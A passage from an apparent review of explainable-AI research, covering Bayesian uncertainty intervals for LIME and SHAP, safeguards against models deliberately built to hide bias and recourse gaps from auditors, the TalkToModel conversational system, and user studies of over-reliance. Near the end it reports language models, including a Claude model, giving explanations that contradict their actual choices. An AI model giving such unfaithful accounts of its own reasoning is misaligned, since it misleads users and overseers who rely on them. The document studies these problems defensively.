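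Chugh and colleagues point out that focused sampling chooses between candidate copies without considering how close each is to the original. Their method, EAGLE, takes closeness into account, and scored 0.802 on COMPAS in 8.2 seconds. It beat BayesLIME on all six data sets.

Slack and colleagues also ran a study with 31 students and researchers with a background in computer science. For each of 15 images of handwritten digits, they generated explanations with different numbers of copies. They kept the best LIME explanation according to its fidelity, a standard measure of fit, and the best BayesLIME explanation according to the density of a zero error. Then they hid the parts of the image that each explanation marked as most important and asked people to name the digit. Hiding parts that matter should make the digit harder to read, so a higher error rate is better. People misnamed 30.7% of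 the digits with BayesLIME's choices hidden and 25.7% with LIME's hidden.

The difference is statistically significant, but the participants never saw an interval, so the study could not test whether intervals help people decide when to trust an explanation. It also measured which parts of a digit people need to recognize it, and a neural network may rely on different parts.

### What a narrow interval leaves out

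The test of the intervals compared them with scores from the same methods, run with 10,000 copies. A narrow interval therefore shows that more copies would hardly change the score, not that the score is faithful to the black box. In the worked example above, the linear model misses the black box's output by about 0.32 on a typical copy (the square root of 0.05/0.5), which is a very poor fit for a probability. The formula still gives the number of copies needed to estimate every score to within 0.01.

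In one experiment, Slack and colleagues compared BayesLIME's scores with known correct ones. They built a function of two variables from four flat pieces, so the correct scores at any point were the slopes of the piece it lay on. Scores with narrower intervals tended to be closer to those slopes. This is encouraging, but a linear explanation fits such a function perfectly except near the edges of the pieces, and that fit isn't guaranteed for real models.

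Slack and colleagues accept both main limits. Their linear explanations may not capture a black box that is highly non-linear around the case. And if BayesLIME and BayesSHAP make their copies in the usual way, they will probably miss the bias in the models that hid it from LIME and SHAP. The interval around race would then be narrow and centred on zero, and the error might also look small, because the disguised model follows a simple, harmless rule on the copies. In the dissertation's conclusion, Slack fairly claims only that these methods "reduced several critical robustness issues". They can show an honest data scientist that 100 copies were too few, but they give almost no help to an auditor facing a dishonest company.

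More recent work deals with sources of uncertainty that BayesLIME's intervals leave out. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) notes that estimated feature scores can vary with the fitted model and the background data as well as with the random copies. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) gives each SHAP score a range and compares those ranges with how much the scores vary when the model is retrained on resampled data, a problem close to that of the twin classifiers. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) scores whole types of input, such as images or text. It uses conformal prediction, which sets the size of an interval from errors on held-out cases, to get guarantees that hold for limited amounts of data. The prediction itself may also be uncertain, and *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) observes that SHAP and LIME scores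 often ignore how uncertain the model is about the case. For example, an applicant could get a precise account of a 40% approval probability when the bank's model had very little data to support that probability.

None of these ranges replaces a direct test of faithfulness. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) reports such a test on a model that classifies disturbances in electrical power. On 300 signals, it measured how well each explanation's ranking of segments matched the classifier's response to their removal. LIME scored 0.05 and KernelSHAP 0.03, almost no relation, while methods that hide segments directly scored between 0.16 and 0.22. The comparison was uneven, because LIME and KernelSHAP had only 128 copies each and one of the other methods used 7,400 model evaluations. Some of the shortfall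 may be sampling noise, which is all that BayesLIME's intervals could have revealed.

Even the result of a direct test depends on what the test measures. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that different measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For example, a film review might contain five words of praise, only one of which an explanation highlights. That word alone may be enough for the model to predict a positive review, in which case the explanation passes a test of sufficiency. But it fails a test of removal, because the model still predicts a positive review from the other four words.

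According to *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), an explanation can also be accurate on average across the neighbourhood but wrong for the cases the user takes it to describe. For example, an explanation that names income and credit score might be wrong for people who share the applicant's income and credit score. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) advises checking faithfulness and robustness instead of assuming them, with a measure that suits the explanation's purpose. A bank that wants to tell applicants why it refused them should at least vary the features it plans to name and see whether the model's output changes.

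### Safeguards for counterfactual explanations

Counterfactual explanations have a related weakness, because a tiny change in the starting point of the search for the nearest approved application can change the result. The models built to hide easy recourse for one group relied on this. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack and colleagues tried three ways to make this manipulation harder, mainly on data about crime in US communities.

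The most effective safeguard was to add random noise to the application before the search begins. The favoured group's hidden advantage in the cost of recourse fell from 20.1-fold to 1.2-fold, and the model also became worse at hiding the ordinary gap between the groups. Accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.3%, which Slack and colleagues count as a drawback of the safeguard. But those figures are for models built to deceive the auditor. The noise affects only the search, so an honest company's model should lose no accuracy. A more likely drawback is inconsistency, since a random starting point can give the same applicant a different answer on each run. Starting the search from the average approved case instead left a 16.9-fold advantage, and starting from a random point left a 4.3-fold one.

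The second safeguard limits which features the search may change. Slack and colleagues removed features ten at a time, from 99 down to 59, and trained a new deceptive model each time. As the number fell, the models lost little accuracy but could no longer produce the easy hidden recourse. The researchers recommend using as few features as possible where safety matters. But a removed feature may be the one an applicant could most easily change to get approved.

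Cutting the model to a quarter of its parameters also shrank the hidden advantage substantially, but accuracy dropped from 80% to 72%. An honest company might well lose accuracy too, because the size limit applies to the model itself. Slack and colleagues suggest using the most compact model that is accurate enough for the job. An outside auditor can add noise or restrict the features without asking anyone, but only the company, or a regulator with power over it, can make the model smaller.

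## Does questioning a model in conversation make its explanations safer to use?

A credible interval gives the loan officer more information about one explanation, but the officer may also want to know whether income matters as much for older applicants, or what would happen if the loan were smaller. LIME and SHAP provide no way to ask follow-up questions, so in later work Slack tried to let people ask such questions in ordinary language.

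### What practitioners asked for

In *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) base their case for questioning models in conversation on half-hour interviews with 26 people who regularly used explanation tools. Fourteen were doctors and researchers who worked with models that diagnose disease, and 12 were policy researchers who studied models for financial decisions such as loan approvals. Lakkaraju conducted the interviews and Slack analysed the answers. All 26 had used LIME and SHAP, but only 11 said they understood the technical details of LIME, and none understood the workings of any other method.

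All 26 interviewees liked getting some understanding of deep learning models, but 25 disliked being unable to hold a conversation about an explanation, and 24 disliked not knowing how accurate it was. "I don't know anything about how correct the explanation is!" one complained. When the interviewer asked what would improve explanations, 25 said full conversations were important and 24 said reliable accuracy measures were.

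Twenty-four people brought up dialogue before the interviewer did, so the questions probably didn't suggest it to them. But they were praising a product that did not yet exist, and interviews with regular users leave out anyone who had given up on the tools. A system could also give users the conversation they want without being accurate.

Lakkaraju and colleagues drew up five principles for interactive explanations:

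1. **Interact appropriately:** work out which explanation each request in a continuing conversation calls for.
2. **Respond appropriately:** give informative answers, with enough context to make sense of them.
3. **Properly calibrated responses:** attach a reliable measure of confidence to each explanation.
4. **Reduce explainability overhead:** spare people from writing code.
5. **Consider context:** interpret each question in the light of earlier ones.

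They also warned that the faults of existing explanations would probably carry over into a dialogue. If LIME gives a different answer on a second run, a chatbot that relies on it may too. They cited BayesLIME as a start on the third principle, but thought other kinds of explanation needed much more work.

### One question's route through TalkToModel

Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) describe such a system in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*. It works with any classifier trained on a table of data. For example, a doctor examining a model that predicts diabetes might ask the system, "What are the three most important features for people older than thirty-five?"

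1. A language model translates the question into a formal query: `filter age greater than 35 and topk 3`.
2. The software finds the people over 35 in the data and runs several explanation methods on the model's predictions for them.
3. It keeps the explanations that do best on a test of faithfulness and finds the three features that matter most for the group.
4. It puts those features into a prewritten sentence and shows it to the doctor.

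If the doctor then asks, "What do you predict for them?", a special command in the query retrieves the earlier filter, so "them" still means people over 35.

The translator is T5, a language model that Slack trained further on 20,000 to 40,000 pairs of questions and queries for each data set. Software generated the pairs by filling 687 templates with the data set's feature names and values. When T5 writes a query, the system blocks any word that would break the rules of the query language. Every query therefore runs, but it may not match what the user asked. On questions that crowd workers had reworded, the largest T5 produced exactly the expected query 76.8% of the time for the diabetes data, 66.4% for COMPAS and 63.5% for German Credit. For questions that combined operations in ways absent from the training data, the figures fell to 51.2%, 24.1% and 44.6%. Today's language models are far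 more capable, so a system built now should make fewer such mistakes.

If the system translates a question into the wrong query, it can give a fluent answer to a different question. The templates offer some protection because they repeat the query's conditions, as in "For the model's predictions on data with age greater than 30.0". A doctor who asked about people over 35 can see that the system used the wrong age.

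Another reason Slack and colleagues used templates was their fear that a language model writing freely would invent information, which they thought unsuitable for high-stakes uses. Lakkaraju and colleagues had already warned that free text is unpredictable and can be incorrect or even offensive, though they accepted that scripts are laborious to write and may be too rigid for a long conversation.

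### How the system picks an explanation

Seventeen of the 26 practitioners wanted the system to decide which explanation method to run. For each prediction, TalkToModel runs LIME with four neighbourhood widths, and KernelSHAP. It then adds a little random noise to the features that each explanation ranks highest and measures how far the prediction moves. If an explanation has found the features that matter, the prediction should move a lot:

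$$\mathrm{Fudge}(f,x,m)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|f(x)-f(x+\epsilon_n\odot m)\bigr|,\qquad \mathrm{Faith}(\phi,f,x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{Fudge}\bigl(f,x,m_k(\phi)\bigr)$$

The row $m$ of ones and zeros marks which features receive noise, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Each $\epsilon_n$ is a fresh draw of noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, and $N$ is 10,000. The row $m_k(\phi)$ marks the $k$ features that explanation $\phi$ ranks highest, and $K$ is half the number of features, rounded down. Adding noise makes no sense for categories such as job type, so the software sometimes swaps in another value from the data.

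Suppose a model has four features, so $K=2$. Adding noise to glucose alone moves the prediction by 0.06 on average, to age alone by 0.02, and to both by 0.07. An explanation that ranks glucose first and age second scores $0.06+0.07=0.13$. An explanation with the reverse order scores $0.02+0.07=0.09$, so the system uses the first explanation. If two scores are within 0.01, it uses the more stable explanation.

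In the dissertation, Slack tested this selection step with two measures from OpenXAI, a toolkit for evaluating explanations. The first is how much the prediction changes when the software alters the half of the features that the explanation ranks highest, and a larger change is better. The second is the same measure for the lower half, and a smaller change is better. The scales differ between data sets, so the numbers can be compared only within a column.

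| Features altered | Explanation | Diabetes | COMPAS | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half (higher is better) | LIME, best width | 0.072 | 0.127 | 3.897 |
| | SHAP | 0.083 | 0.117 | 2.094 |
| | Selected by the system | 0.107 | 0.138 | 4.011 |
| Bottom half (lower is better) | LIME, best width | 0.020 | 0.026 | 0.774 |
| | SHAP | 0.031 | 0.031 | 3.007 |
| | Selected by the system | 0.006 | 0.023 | 0.788 |

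Selection was significantly better than each individual method in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, the bottom half for German Credit, it beat SHAP but not LIME. These results are less impressive than they look, because the top-half measure is nearly the same as the rule the system uses to choose explanations. Any procedure that picks the explanation whose top features change the prediction most should do well when tested on whether those features change it. The bottom-half results are somewhat better evidence, although they also come from altering features and measuring how the output changes.

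Selection also can't produce a good explanation if all five candidates are bad, as they may be when a developer has disguised the model. In the paper's sample conversation, the system reports that body mass index (BMI) ranks 2.86 on average among eight features, with a 95% interval from 2.685 to 3.035. It doesn't score how faithful the explanations behind that ranking are, though such a score would be closer to what the 24 practitioners wanted. Slack and colleagues write that TalkToModel warns users about inaccurate explanations, but they did not test whether people act on the warnings.

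### The comparison with a dashboard

Slack and colleagues then compared TalkToModel with a popular open-source dashboard, in which people click through menus and charts. They recruited 13 machine learning practitioners with graduate-level training and 45 health workers, 43 of whom had at most read articles about machine learning. Each person used each tool to answer five multiple-choice questions about a model that predicts diabetes, and could choose "Could not determine". The last column below counts that answer as wrong.

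| Group | Tool | Questions answered (%) | Correct, of those answered (%) | Correct, of all questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health workers | Dashboard | 74.7 | 66.1 | 49 |
| | TalkToModel | 86.2 | 91.8 | 79 |
| Practitioners | Dashboard | 73.8 | 62.5 | 46 |
| | TalkToModel | 93.9 | 100.0 | 94 |

Participants took a median of 76.3 seconds per question with TalkToModel and 158.8 with the dashboard. Among the health workers, 37 of 45 found TalkToModel easier and 33 said they would be more likely to use it. Of the 13 practitioners, 11 found it easier, 11 felt faster with it and 9 felt more confident in their answers, but only 7 said they would be more likely to use it. One explained, "I would almost always rather look at the data myself".

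These are large differences, and the 13 practitioners' results suggest the dashboard was awkward even for experts. Nearly half of all the mistakes made with the dashboard came from two questions about the top features for individual predictions, which took several steps to answer there but only one typed sentence in TalkToModel.

But the questions tested whether people could find and read the software's output. One question was whether glucose mattered more than age to the model's prediction for a particular patient. Someone who correctly copied an unfaithful attribution would have been marked correct. Participants also didn't have to decide whether to accept a diagnosis, so the study could not show whether conversation helps people trust good predictions and doubt bad ones. Slack and colleagues warn that an easier tool could give people without technical expertise "a false sense of trust".

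### Do people notice when the model is wrong?

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this on 306 people, who judged ten loan applications each. For every application, participants first decided alone, then saw an AI's advice and could change their decision. The advice was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice. Each of the other four groups could also consult one source of explanations: a dashboard, a scripted chatbot, a scripted chatbot that steered them towards the features they had relied on themselves, or a GPT-4 chatbot that answered open-ended questions in its own words.

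| Group | Final accuracy | Switched when wrong and the AI was right | Held firm when right and the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Dashboard | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Scripted chatbot | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.23 |
| Steering chatbot | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.11 |

People with any kind of explanation gave up correct answers much more often than people who saw only the advice. The GPT-4 group did so most often, and significantly more than the dashboard group. The GPT-4 group was also the worst at naming the features that SHAP ranked highest, even though it spent the longest on the study, an average of 62 minutes compared with 34 for the dashboard group. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

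Gaole He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which an explanation makes people feel they understand a system better than they do. This fits the results, but the experiment did not isolate the cause. Anyone who always followed the AI would have scored 70%, more than any group managed. But banks keep a human reviewer largely to catch the other 30%, and a reviewer who abandons nearly nine in ten correct objections catches few of those errors.

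The result doesn't apply directly to TalkToModel, which lets people ask questions freely but gives scripted answers. The scripted chatbot was not significantly worse than the dashboard on any measure of reliance, and it was the only tool that made people significantly better than the advice-only group at switching when they should. Slack's choice of templates therefore looks sensible. But He and colleagues' GPT-4 chatbot differed from the scripted ones in both how people asked questions and how it answered, and either could explain the difference in results.

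A smaller experiment found neither harm nor benefit from conversation. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues had 42 people predict bicycle rentals with help from a model deliberately trained on too little data. Everyone saw charts of how each feature affected the prediction. Half could question a language model about the charts, and the other half had a fixed page of questions and answers. Both groups predicted rentals better than the model did. The chat group correctly answered 50% of questions about how the model worked, against 47% for the other group, and identified 34% of its weak spots, against 31%. These differences were well within chance, and Kruschel and colleagues call the results preliminary. They also removed the chatbot before the final test, so they measured what people had learned from it rather than how well they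 worked with it.

During practice, their participants saw the true number of rentals after each prediction, feedback that a loan officer often lacks. In the four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted their reliance on an AI adviser only when they learned the right answers. Otherwise, an adviser that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Talking further with the same adviser is therefore a poor way to find out whether it is reliable, and a bank would do better to show its officers which past loans borrowers repaid.

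Experience with AI may also affect how often explanations mislead people. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), when an AI wrongly disagreed with people who had no experience of AI, text explanations led them to switch to its answer 73.3% of the time. Among people with experience, text explanations did so 36.9% of the time and bar charts 59.0%. Nearly all the health workers who liked TalkToModel had little or no experience of machine learning.

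### When a language model writes the explanation

In the dissertation's last chapter, Slack proposed going beyond templates to a system that might compose its own replies and write its own code to analyse a model. It might also examine the altered copies of an input that LIME generates and describe the model's behaviour in words, which could capture details that a linear model misses.

Language models can write a good-looking explanation without any such evidence. *From XAI to Stories* (2026) compared 660 explanations of predictions written by language models, some with SHAP or LIME results in the prompt and some without. Other language models graded them. Including the SHAP or LIME results improved only the grade for relevance to experts, and only slightly. The models wrote coherent explanations from the context alone. So a coherent paragraph about a refused loan doesn't show that the language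 model used the attributions, or that the attributions were right.

A language model can also explain its own answers. Slack's work asks whether such explanations can mislead people, and recent tests show that they can, at least sometimes. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps other models predict what it will do in similar cases. The explanations helped for every model in the main comparison, and for the best ones they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But in a dilemma about a car and pedestrians, one model contradicted its own explanation by choosing to swerve after the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, since superseded, gave a similarly misleading explanation on the same question.

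*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no special access to how it reached that answer, and that asking for an explanation may change the answer itself. It also argues that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for such explanations. These are reasons for caution about the encouraging result, but predicting a model's behaviour in new cases is useful whatever the explanation reveals about how the model works. For example, a loan officer who is told that income decided the case mainly needs to know whether a higher income would change the decision.

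Training may make a model's explanations of its own answers more faithful. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, used a feature attribution method to find words that probably drove a model's answers, then trained the model to give those words as its explanation. Its explanations became more faithful on all three tasks they tried, with signs of improvement on tasks outside the training. But the model could also learn to repeat the attribution method's mistakes.
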